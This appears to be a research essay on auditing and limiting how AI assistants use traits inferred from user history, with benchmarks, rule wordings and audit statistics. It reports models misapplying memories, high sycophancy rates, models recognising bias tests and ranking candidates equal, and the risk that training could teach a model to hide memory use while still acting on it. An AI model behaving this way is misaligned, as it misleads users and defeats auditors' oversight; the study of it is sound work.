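Suppose half of all users have a trait, such as being a parent, and an intermediate result predicts it correctly 80% of the time, with equally many errors in each direction. Given the trait, the remaining uncertainty about the prediction is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. Given the prediction, the uncertainty about the trait is the same. The uncertainty about both together is 1 bit for the trait plus 0.72 bits for the prediction, so the association is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72)/1.72, or about 0.16.

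| How often the guess is right | Association |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 1 |

The scale is therefore easy to misread. A threshold of 0.5 would let an assistant act on guesses that are right nine times out of ten, so it is less strict than it sounds.

Suppose the assistant gives one of two pieces of advice, and its guess about the user always determines which. Its guesses about two random users differ half the time, so the influence is 0.5. If the guess determines the advice in only a fifth of requests, the influence is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

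In one of their case studies, Datta and colleagues regard a score of 0.1 on both measures as relatively strong proxy use. With both thresholds at 0.1, the assistant that always follows an 80% accurate guess would be in breach. The one that follows it in a fifth of requests would not, because its influence is exactly 0.1 and a breach requires more than δ. A regulator who thinks one request in five is too many would need a lower δ.

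### Rare traits and small groups

Thresholds that work for a common trait can fail for a rare one. Suppose 3% of users are pregnant, and the assistant knows exactly which ones. It always advises them to wait before applying for a promotion and tells everyone else to apply. The association is 1, but two random users seldom differ in whether they are pregnant, so the influence is only 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.06. With δ at 0.1, this would not count as using the trait, even though pregnancy alone determines the advice. An auditor could avoid the problem by setting δ separately for each trait, for instance as a share of the highest influence the trait could have.

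Association also depends on how common the trait is. If 95% of pregnant users and 5% of others ask a certain question, the association is 0.55 when half of all users are pregnant but about 0.22 when 3% are. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, discusses a similar problem in lending. Suppose a piece of information counts as a proxy if at least 95% of the people it picks out belong to the protected group. The information must then be at least 19 times as common among members as among others if the group is half the population, and about 614 times as common if the group is 3%. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, suggests fixing this ratio instead, so that the same strength of evidence is required for every group.

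Sharma also objects that averages over a whole population can miss a small group whose trait is obvious. Suppose a tenth of pregnant users ask how to time contractions and nobody else does. Anyone who asks is then certain to be pregnant, but if 3% of users are pregnant, the association between asking and being pregnant is only about 0.07, because most pregnant users don't ask. His own test therefore uses the single most revealing value of each piece of information.

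The result also depends on the population chosen. Tschantz points out that a proxy could be unrelated to a trait in the world, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. For an assistant, the auditor must also choose which requests to include. If one request in fifty is about careers, and a balanced guess decides the advice in all of those and no others, its influence is 0.5 for career questions but 0.01 overall. It makes sense to measure influence separately for each kind of request, especially where bad advice could be harmful, because the formula gives a change in a recipe the same weight as a change in career advice.

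### Why outputs alone cannot define use

Before turning to the inside of the program, Datta and colleagues considered definitions that depend only on which output a program gives for each input. They listed four properties that such a definition ought to have:

- *Explicit use:* if the trait is an input and changing it can change the output, the program uses the trait.
- *Preprocessing:* if a program uses the trait, it still does so when it computes one of its inputs from the others instead of receiving it.
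- *Dummy:* adding or removing an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- *Independence:* if the inputs carry no information about the trait, the program does not use it.

They proved that no definition can have all four. Let Z be 1 for the half of people who have a trait and 0 for the rest, and let X be the result of an unrelated coin toss, also 1 or 0. Let Y be 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they are the same. A program receives Y and Z and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Changing Z while keeping Y fixed changes the output, so the program uses the trait.

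Next, we give the program X as an additional input that it ignores. By the dummy property, it still uses the trait. Then we have it compute Y from X and Z instead of receiving Y as an input. By the preprocessing property, it still uses the trait. But the output now always equals X, because comparing with Z twice cancels Z out. Z no longer has any effect, so we can remove it by the dummy property. The remaining program receives a coin toss and outputs it. The first three properties imply that this program uses the trait, which contradicts the independence property.

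Datta and colleagues responded by basing their definition on how a program is written, so it can classify two programs differently even if they always give the same outputs. This can happen if one program computes the trait and then cancels its effect, while the other never computes it.

Tests of outputs still have value despite the theorem. The program in the proof treats people the same whether or not they have the trait, so they have little reason to care that the trait affected its intermediate steps. One could weaken the preprocessing property so that it does not apply when the trait's effect cancels out in every case. A limit meant to protect people from altered advice would lose little from this change. The masked advertisements would still count as using the trait, because pregnancy changes what each customer receives.

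Tschantz compares a wider range of definitions, based on statistical association, causation or intention, and finds no single correct one. He distinguishes a proxy's *capacity* to stand in for a trait from the system's *use* of that proxy. The woman's old questions have that capacity as soon as they are in the prompt, but the assistant has used them only if they affected its answer.

### Judging and removing a use

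Even clear proxy use may be proper. Tschantz's example is a program that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test. The test result is associated with race and determines the prediction, but objecting that the program uses race would be odd, because the result bears so directly on the disease.

Datta and colleagues leave such cases to an outside judge, which they call a "normative judgment oracle". An auditor shows the judge the intermediate result and how it affects the output, and the use counts as a violation only if the judge finds it improper. They expect that in a large company, the judge would be a team with expertise in law, ethics and technology.

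Their case studies show what the judge would have to decide. A model that predicted which pupils would get poor grades relied on how little they studied, which was also a proxy for drinking alcohol. The researchers considered this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more worried that a model for choosing whom to show contraceptive advertisements in Indonesia relied on women's education, which was a proxy for religion.

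The judge gives a separate verdict on each use, and so can treat the ibuprofen and promotion answers differently. But the judge can't use the mathematics to choose the verdict. People who disagree about whether career advice should take maternity leave into account will still disagree after measuring the association and influence exactly.

The researchers' software finds proxy use by computing both measures for every expression in a program and returning those that reach the thresholds. They proved that it finds every case their definition covers in the kinds of program it can analyse. It requires data showing which people have the trait, so an auditor looking for misuse of pregnancy status may have to infer who is pregnant. The researchers defend this inference because its purpose is different.

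They tried the method on a model that predicts income from US census data, with marital status as the protected trait. The strongest proxy was an input called "relationship", which was essentially a more detailed version of marital status. When they removed it and retrained the model, the new model combined age, sex and investment losses into another proxy.

Their repair replaces part of the offending computation with a constant, which is the same for everyone. Of the replacements that bring association or influence below the threshold, it uses the one that loses the least accuracy, and it repeats this until no improper use remains. When they inserted artificial proxies into a model and repaired it, accuracy fell in proportion to the proxies' influence.

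For a rare trait, the most accurate constant will often be the value for people who don't have it. Repairing an assistant's use of pregnancy could therefore mean treating every user as not pregnant. That would be dangerous when a pregnant user asks about ibuprofen, unless the judge had exempted the use of pregnancy in answering such questions.

### What does not carry over to language models

The measure of influence assumes that one can easily tell whether an output has changed. But a language model may phrase its answer differently each time it receives the same prompt, so if any difference counts, even an irrelevant fact can seem to have a large influence. Averaging over many answers helps, but trivial changes to the prompt's wording can still shift the average. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A.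 Fisher was great. A change such as adding full stops to his initials raised the share of "yes" answers from about 87% to 95%. The paper proposes counting a difference only if it is larger than what harmless rewordings produce.

An auditor can also reduce each answer to a decision, such as "apply" or "wait", and compare how often the model gives each. If the answer is a number, such as a target salary, the size of the change matters. Yeom and colleagues adapted the definition to simple numerical models by replacing "the output differs" with the squared difference between the two outputs. Neither approach measures changes in emphasis or encouragement, which can matter just as much in career advice.

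A harder problem is that a language model has no readable list of steps. One can write its calculations out as a program, but Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the program for a deep neural network would be too long to search. Their software also misses many weak proxies that are influential only together, and a language model may spread its information about a pregnancy over thousands of internal numbers.

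Researchers try to recover meaningful steps by matching a network's activity to a simpler algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. They obtained perfect matches on a language task even for untrained models with random weights. An auditor who allowed such complex mappings could "find" a step that checks for pregnancy in a model that has none. Allowing only simple mappings avoids this, but could miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

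The choice of method can also change the finding. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analysed how the small, old model GPT-2 performs one language task, using thousands of combinations of settings taken from published software. In 73% of pairs of combinations, the two gave different explanations of how the model worked. Of the two most common explanations, one placed the behaviour in the model's early layers and the other in its late layers. The study covered only one model and one task, but if a definition of use depends on finding intermediate steps, auditors need to agree on what those steps are.

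Finding a trait inside a model would satisfy only half of the definition, because a model can represent a trait and barely use it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how the open model Mistral-7B represents demographic groups when it predicts their answers to opinion surveys. Parts of the model arranged the groups much as their real opinions differ, but replacing a person's entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

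Datta and colleagues also assume an honest operator, who gives the auditor the real program and representative data and does not try to evade detection. This assumption fits poorly with their masked retailer, who hides the inference on purpose. An operator who knew the rules could split a proxy into many pieces, each with too little influence to count. Even an honest provider of an assistant may be unable to supply what the method needs, because its own engineers can't read the model's steps either.

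Simulating ignorance is also harder for a language model that has read the revealing text than for an ordinary program, in which an engineer can replace a step with a constant. The model has to hold back what it has just read. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) found that many open models fail to do this when they play a character who could not have heard the information.

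The definition fits the software around the model much better than it fits the model itself. Like an ordinary program, a memory system produces intermediate results that an auditor with access can read, such as the saved entry "User is pregnant". The auditor can check how closely such entries track actual pregnancies, then replace one user's entry with another's and see whether the advice changes. These checks would not detect a pregnancy that the model infers from old questions while writing the answer.

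## Writing a use limit that a model can follow

A provider can't simply remove an inferred trait, such as a user's pregnancy, from a language model's calculations. It has to instruct the model when to use the trait, train it to behave that way, or keep the text that reveals the trait out of the prompt. Each option requires someone to decide on the rule first.

### Five ways to word the rule

If the work trip falls in the last month of the woman's pregnancy, when many airlines wouldn't let her fly, the assistant should propose an earlier date in the letter to her employer without hinting at the reason. When she asks about ibuprofen, it should warn her about taking it in pregnancy. When advising her on the promotion, it shouldn't tell her to wait on the assumption that she wants a quieter year, although it might mention that applying now could raise her maternity pay.

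A provider could write the rule in at least five ways:

- *Ban by trait:* never let a user's pregnancy, health, religion or politics affect an answer.
- *Table of traits and tasks:* use a pregnancy for questions about medicines, food and travel, and for nothing else.
- *Necessity test:* use a trait only if the answer would otherwise be wrong.
- *Invariance rule:* adapt the wording to the user, but give everyone the same facts and the same verdict.
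- *Mention rule:* use a trait only if the user has brought it up in this conversation.

If the assistant follows the rule and asks the woman nothing, the results are roughly these:

| Rule | Letter about the trip | Ibuprofen | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by trait | Accepts a date when she can't fly | May recommend the drug | Doesn't tell her to wait because of the pregnancy, but leaves out maternity pay |
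| Table of traits and tasks | Depends on whether the letter counts as travel or work | Warns her | Same as under the ban |
| Necessity test | Depends on whether an impossible date makes a letter "wrong" | Warns her | Depends on whether the model thinks "apply now" is wrong |
| Invariance rule | Unclear, because a letter gives no verdict | Recommends the drug, or warns everyone | Same verdict for everyone, but emphasis may differ |
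| Mention rule | Accepts a date when she can't fly | May recommend the drug | Same as under the ban, unless she mentions the pregnancy |

The ban is simple, but it fails where the inference is most useful. An exception for serious danger would fix the ibuprofen answer but not the letter.

A table is more flexible, and people can argue about each row before the product launches. But some requests don't fit any row. If the woman asks for a weekend hotel with a hot tub, she is asking about leisure, yet doctors advise against very hot baths in pregnancy. Advice about the promotion would need two rows, one for maternity pay and one for everything else.

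The necessity test looks best in theory, but it relies on the model to decide what would be wrong, using the same assumptions that the rule should restrain. A model that assumes pregnant women should avoid new responsibilities will regard "apply now" as bad advice, so the test will let it take the pregnancy into account. The test works better for drug safety, where there is a medical standard outside the model. It doesn't cover answers that are correct but incomplete, such as career advice that omits maternity pay.

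A tester can check an invariance rule by comparing two users' answers directly. But the verdict on ibuprofen should be different for a pregnant user, unless the assistant gives everyone the same list of warnings. The provider could instead require the same verdict only for people in the same *relevant* circumstances, but someone would then have to decide whether pregnancy is relevant, which is what the rule was supposed to settle. The rule also lets a model drop or reorder options, and the experiments on pay negotiation and omitted options found large differences of that kind.

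The mention rule is probably the easiest for a model to follow, because the model only has to check the current conversation. Kaneko and colleagues tested a similar condition in their instruction against presupposing traits. But people don't always know which traits matter, so someone who has taken ibuprofen for years may see no reason to mention a pregnancy. Mentioning a trait also isn't the same as agreeing to its use. If the woman starts by asking about prenatal vitamins and then turns to the promotion, the rule lets the model use her pregnancy in both answers.

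A combination does better than any of the five: *use whatever the history suggests to prevent harm, but on questions of choice use only what the user has brought up, and ask about the rest.* The assistant would then warn her about ibuprofen, ask whether the dates of the trip suit her, and ask whether she has plans for the coming year that bear on the promotion. It still has to tell the two kinds of question apart, and it will sometimes get this wrong. But if it mistakes a question of harm for one of choice, it still asks before answering, and it can also ask when it is unsure. An unnecessary question does the user much less harm than a year's delay or a dangerous drug.

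### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's published rules now contain something close to this. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

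*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article for IT professionals, covers the subsection in detail. The subsection's main rule is that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". This limits how context influences a response, as well as whether the response mentions it. Anthropic's and Google's defaults on sensitive topics are less explicit about influence.

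OpenAI's rule is looser than a necessity test because the model should weigh the benefit of using a piece of context against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misread it, or that it will reach the wrong audience. Under other provisions relevant to inferred traits, the model should distinguish what a user said from what it concluded, and state its assumption or ask if something is unclear or sensitive. It should also answer fully and correctly when asked how it used context, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

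A model breaks these provisions if it guesses that the woman is pregnant and advises her to wait without mentioning the guess. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the same subsection as an instruction to work context into answers silently or naturally when possible. The two instructions are compatible if the model uses harmless details silently, such as a preference for metric units, and asks about sensitive ones. The model then has to decide during the conversation which details are sensitive.

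Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. Cornelißen reports one such example, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Hardly anyone would disagree, since she stated the trait herself and the rule concerns disclosure to third parties. An example in which she asks for career advice would have clarified much more.

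An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), instead committed OpenAI to never letting personalisation in its own products, such as ChatGPT, override any principle above the "guideline" level. Mowshowitz explains that guidelines are weak defaults that a model may set aside for implicit reasons, whereas a user must override a user-level principle explicitly. An inferred trait could therefore change a default about tone, but not a higher-level principle. This commitment resembles the invariance rule and has the same gap. Advice to wait a year may be honest, polite and factually correct, and so may break no principle, even if the model gave it because of the pregnancy.

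According to Cornelißen, the new version also never allows preferences that a model derives from context to override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. So if the woman writes "ignore my health when I ask about work", that instruction should override any preference the model infers from her old conversations.

OpenAI cautions that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Four benchmarks give some idea of how well models follow such rules, although none tested adherence to the Model Spec itself.

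### Telling models to be selective

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave stored preferences out of messages where they don't belong. It used ten invented users and 39 formal tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or asking a court clerk for an accommodation at a hearing. Each user had about 152 memories, five of which were preferences about the assistant's role, format, tone and use of markers such as emojis, and about what to call the user. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each message, keeping only the cases on which all three agreed.

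The *misapplication rate* is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applied, and the *appropriate application rate* is the share of suitable preferences that it applied. The researchers measured both rates with the default prompt alone and with two sentences added to it. The added sentences told the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms.

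| Model | Misapplied, default | Misapplied, with instruction | Rightly applied, default | Rightly applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

In one loan application, a model addressed the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard". The models were partly doing as instructed, because the default prompt followed the template ChatGPT used for memories in September 2025, which said that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed".

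Yoon and colleagues rightly conclude that prompting does not fully solve the problem. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.2 applied about a fifth of the unsuitable preferences. But the trade-off is encouraging, since the instruction cut wrong uses by between 19 and 74 percentage points and right uses by less than 4 points.

The researchers also report that models which apply more of the suitable preferences tend to apply more of the unsuitable ones. This pattern is weaker among the four models in the table. With the default prompt, all four applied 87% to 89% of the suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. Holding back an unsuitable preference therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from applying a suitable one.

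Letting a model reason at length before answering did not help by itself. In two model families, it raised both rates. The written reasoning often treated the preferences, such as a sarcastic tone and a school newsletter format, as a checklist to complete. But with the added instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B misapplied fewer preferences and correctly applied more than the version without reasoning. Reasoning apparently helps a model carry out whatever it takes its task to be, so the wording of the task matters a great deal.

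These preferences are much easier to handle than an inferred pregnancy. The users had stated them, any reader can see an emoji in a legal letter, and the three researchers agreed on 94% of the candidates. People would probably agree much less on whether a pregnancy should affect career advice.

### One preference in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) made the decision harder by changing the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same. One user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In one version, he has plenty of credit on his wristband. In the other, he has only enough for the self-serve urn. He has the same preference in both versions, but it should determine the answer only in the first.

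The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs on subjects like food, films and daily routines. Eight recent models first chose among four prepared replies, then wrote their own. A model succeeds on a pair only if it gets both situations right.

When the models chose among prepared replies, success ranged from 24% of pairs for Grok 4.6 to 66% for Claude Opus 5. When they wrote their own answers, they succeeded on only 4% to 18%. The usual mistake, in 71% to 92% of pairs, was to follow the preference in both situations. Claude Opus 5 chose the cheap coffee when it was one of the prepared replies, but when writing its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get his coffee later at another shop.

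The researchers then tried a stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies. In the multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 5's wrong uses fell from 11.5% to 3.6%, but right uses also fell for seven of the eight models. In free answers, the rate at which GPT-6 Astra followed the preference in both situations fell from 71% to 54%. That was the lowest rate among the five models tested this way, and the highest was 85.5%. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 18% to 27%.

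A provider that checks a use limit with multiple-choice questions will therefore overestimate how well its assistant follows the limit. A prepared reply that sets the preference aside may give the model a cue that is missing when it writes for a real user.

The low success rates need some qualification. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged all the free answers. The scores also exclude pairs in which an answer gave both options without choosing, such as one thing if the user is alone and another if he has company. A conditional answer like this would often be best when an assistant isn't sure whether a user is pregnant, but it receives no credit.

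### What models lose by holding back

A model can avoid every wrong use of its memories by ignoring them. *PersistBench* guards against this with three sets of questions. In 200 questions, memories from one part of a user's life could intrude on an unrelated request, which the researchers call *cross-domain leakage*. In another 200, a stored belief or trait could make the model too agreeable. The last 100 can't be answered well without using a memory.

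The researchers placed between 4 and 16 memories in each prompt and tested 18 models. For the leakage and sycophancy sets, they counted a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. The median failure rates were 53% for leakage and 98% for sycophancy. Models missed a useful memory, at least in part, in a median of 16.5% of cases.

| Model | Cross-domain leakage | Sycophancy | Missed useful memories |
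|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

These rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because one model proposed combinations of memories and requests for the questions, and a search program kept developing those that most reliably made other models fail. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 had similarly low leakage rates, but GPT-4o missed more than half of the useful memories, while Claude Opus 4.5 missed almost none. Across all 18 models, the link between leaking less and missing more was weak, so a developer doesn't have to accept more missed memories to reduce leakage.

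Instructions produced a clearer trade-off. On five models, the researchers compared ChatGPT's usual memory prompt with a permissive instruction to personalise every response and a restrictive instruction to ignore memories unless they were "strictly necessary to answer correctly", which is the necessity test almost word for word. The restrictive prompt gave the models fewer chances to misuse memories but also suppressed useful personalisation.

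Two other prompts were designed to strike a better balance. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one after reading the criteria for scoring the answers. An optimisation program produced the other by repeatedly revising it based on models' answers and the judge's reasons for marking them down. The revised prompt told the model to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. It offered a good compromise on both kinds of failure, while the prompt based on the criteria did so only for leakage. A provider may therefore write a better rule by studying its assistant's mistakes than by starting from the principle. But the program used 20 examples of each kind from the same benchmark, so its prompt may work less well elsewhere.

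*OP-Bench* found a similar trade-off with older, smaller models. It scores answers from 0 to 100 for avoiding irrelevant personal details, flattery and repetition. GPT-4o mini scored 83 without memory and between 40 and 56 with four memory systems. Even on questions that had nothing to do with the user, such as the difference between two web protocols, its score fell from almost 100 to 38 with one of them. The memory systems kept retrieving entries when none were relevant, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. However, attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

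The researchers tried five ways of checking or condensing memories after the system retrieved them. With GPT-4o mini, the most effective methods raised the main score by up to 20%, but they often lowered scores on a separate test of remembering facts, by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved scores on the fact test raised the main score by at most 6.7%.

How many right uses a limit prevents therefore depends heavily on how well a model can recognise wrong ones. In *BenchPreS*, where the unsuitable preferences were glaring, a two-sentence limit prevented many wrong uses and few right ones. When the decision depends on a detail of the user's situation, a stricter rule makes models more cautious in general, so they also avoid some right uses. Advice about the promotion is more like the second case.

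### Keeping memories out of the prompt

A model can't use a memory that it never receives, so a provider can enforce a limit in software instead of relying on the model to obey. The simplest filter scores how similar each memory is in meaning to the request and passes on only those that score high enough. In *PersistBench*, raising the required similarity from 0% to 60% reduced leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the strict filter was little better than having no memory.

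Such a filter could select the wrong memories for the woman. When she asks about ibuprofen for a sore back, it may withhold her earlier question about folic acid, the evidence that would protect her, because the two questions have little in common. If she once asked whether to tell her manager about the pregnancy before her appraisal, the filter would let that memory through when she asks about a promotion, because the topics are so similar.

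Another option is to have a second model choose the memories. In *PersistBench*, this reduced leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures on useful memories only from 19% to 27%, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged. Sycophancy probably persisted because a user's mistaken belief about money is relevant to a question about money, so a relevance filter lets it through.

Lu and colleagues found the same weakness. In 98.6% of their pairs, a relevance filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations, although the preference should have guided only one of the two answers. A component that judged separately whether to *apply* the preference did much better, using it 62.7 percentage points more often when it fitted than when it didn't. That is close to the 64.9-point difference that Claude Opus 5 achieved in the multiple-choice test. A filter for a use limit should therefore check whether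 a memory ought to change this answer, not only whether it concerns the same subject.

A provider could also withhold the user profile from whole types of task, as the Meta researchers suggested for questions that call for correction or disagreement. It could go further by sorting memories into separate compartments, such as health, work and money, and opening only those that a request needs. *PersistBench* similarly recommends making memory use depend on the subject of the task or the user's purpose.

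Compartments implement the table of traits and tasks in software. They would keep the questions about folic acid out of the career advice and make them available for the ibuprofen answer, even if the model is bad at ignoring information. But they would also repeat the table's mistakes. An assistant that could read only the work compartment would accept a trip in the last month of her pregnancy. Clues to a trait also end up in different compartments, since the system might file the wider shoes under shopping and a request to move meetings for a clinic appointment under work. Compartments also don't limit how the model uses clues in the current conversation.

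For important decisions, the assistant could reduce these errors by asking before it uses information from another compartment. For example, when it advises her on the promotion, it could ask whether to consider anything outside her work conversations.

### Training a model to hold back

Yoon and colleagues argue that models need training that teaches them when to leave a preference out. When a model succeeded, its written reasoning tended to list the stored preferences, judge each one against the recipient and task, and exclude those that clashed. The researchers suggest adding such reasoning to the training data. *PersistBench* also proposes a training change, which is to penalise models when memory influences their responses inappropriately. Neither study trained a model this way, so how well it would work is unknown.

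Pairs like those in *PairPref* would be a good basis for training. If a model gets a reward only when it handles both situations in a pair correctly, it can't succeed by always using a trait or always ignoring it. A developer could give the model the same history of questions about folic acid and sleep, then ask about ibuprofen in one case and a promotion in the other. To earn the reward, the model would have to let the history change its answer about ibuprofen but not its advice on whether to apply for the promotion. Ordinary user ratings can't provide this signal, since people rarely know what influenced an answer.

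Somebody still has to decide which answer is correct in each case. *BenchPreS* kept only the cases on which all its annotators agreed. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a training set built the same way would lack the disputed cases, which most need a rule. A developer could reward the model for asking the user in those cases.

Training a model against the automatic judges in these benchmarks carries the same risk as training it on user ratings, because the model could learn to hide the signs of a memory and still base its advice on that memory. To avoid this, the developer would have to compare the model's advice with and without the woman's history, and penalise any difference that the pregnancy doesn't justify.

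## Checking whether an assistant keeps to a use limit

Anyone with an account can compare an assistant's answers to users with and without a trait, or ask the assistant what influenced its advice. Other checks need the model's activations or the provider's records of what went into each prompt, which outsiders can rarely get.

### Comparing answers from outside

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes the user's trait and keeps the question the same. For the promotion, the auditor could write two chat histories. In one, the user asks about folic acid, wider shoes and sleeping on her left side, and in the other, about vitamin D, waterproof shoes and sleeping through traffic noise. After each history, she asks the same question about the promotion, in separate conversations, and the auditor records whether the assistant recommends applying or waiting.

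A check needs several answers per history, because models often change their answers even when the input stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the same invented patients through a medical AI system ten times. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the system had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Career advice also has few fixed criteria, so it may well vary a lot between runs too.

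Small changes in wording add more noise. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The auditor therefore needs a third history that differs from the second in an unimportant way, such as listing vitamin C instead of vitamin D. If this swap changes the advice as much as folic acid does, the test gives no evidence that pregnancy matters.

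### A small audit of the promotion question

Suppose the auditor writes 200 versions of the question, varying the job, salary and time in the post, and collects ten answers to each version with each of the two histories. That makes 4,000 answers, or 2,000 pairs. The table gives the expected results for two imaginary assistants, assuming for simplicity that each assistant's rates are the same for every version.

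| | Ignores the pregnancy | Uses the pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends waiting, neutral history | 25% | 20% |
| Recommends waiting, pregnancy history | 25% | 30% |
| Pairs with different verdicts | 750 | 760 |
| "Wait" only with the pregnancy history | 375 | 480 |
| "Wait" only with the neutral history | 375 | 280 |

The second assistant tells pregnant users to wait 10 percentage points more often, yet its verdicts differ in almost the same number of pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues explain why. If p is the probability of "wait" with one history and q the probability with the other, the expected share of pairs that differ is

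½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The first part is the noise between repeated runs, and only the second comes from the trait. For the second assistant, the noise is 0.37 and the pregnancy adds just 0.01. An auditor who only counts changed answers would miss this effect, but one who also looks at the direction of the changes would see that 480 pairs changed one way and 280 the other. The auditor can then use McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, to check whether such a split could easily arise by chance.

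The auditor should decide beforehand what difference is tolerable and pass the assistant only if the whole 95% confidence interval is within that margin. With a margin of 5 points and 2,000 pairs, the interval extends about 2.7 points on either side of the measured difference, which must therefore be below about 2.3 points. The first assistant would pass roughly nine times in ten, and the second almost never. An assistant with a true difference of exactly 5 points would pass about one time in forty. With only 200 pairs, the interval would extend 8.5 points on either side, and even an assistant that ignored the pregnancy could not pass.

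These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the pregnancy might matter for some versions of the question and not others. The auditor should therefore calculate the interval from the 200 average differences, one per version. Looking at each version separately also helps catch effects that cancel out overall.

The margin is a value judgement, since a 5-point difference would mean that one pregnant user in twenty gets different advice. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took their margins from disparities reported in earlier research. They tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. For rankings of job candidates, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as their margin. For lending and triage rankings, their data were too imprecise to detect or exclude one. They also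 planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test their method, which recovered the larger ones well but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. An auditor of the promotion advice could do the same by secretly instructing the assistant, in some runs, to tell pregnant users to wait.

The audit should also compare the content and tone of the answers, because two answers can both recommend applying while only one is encouraging. In their first experiment, Born and colleagues collected 6,000 open-ended answers about job negotiations and extracted every employment term the model suggested. Standard items such as health benefits came up about equally often for women and men, but 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women. In the promotion example, the auditor could count how often answers mention workload, pay or parental leave. People who don't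 know which history the assistant read could also rate how encouraging each answer is.

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates equal when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties therefore do not prove that the models were hiding a bias, but they make the test uninformative. The promotion audit avoids this problem because the assistant never sees both histories at once.

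### Why a stated trait is a poor substitute

Comparing the assistant's answers with and without "User is pregnant" in its memory would show only how it uses a stated trait, as with the profiles in SycoDrift, though this test would be easier to run.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary and legal advice. The researchers signalled the user's race by a direct statement, a name, a dialect or earlier conversations. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users from a direct statement, but fewer than 2% from earlier conversations. An audit using only one type of signal would have differed from the majority of signals on the direction of the racial difference in 32% of cases, and on the direction of the gender difference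 in 23%. The race that a model guessed often predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had signalled.

A test that tells the model a user's trait can find an effect that never occurs in practice, because the model doesn't infer the trait from clues. It can also miss an effect that comes from the clues themselves. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) prefaced requests for advice with real conversations from users who had reported their own traits. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged only $342, but individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic predicted the advice better than the user's traits did.

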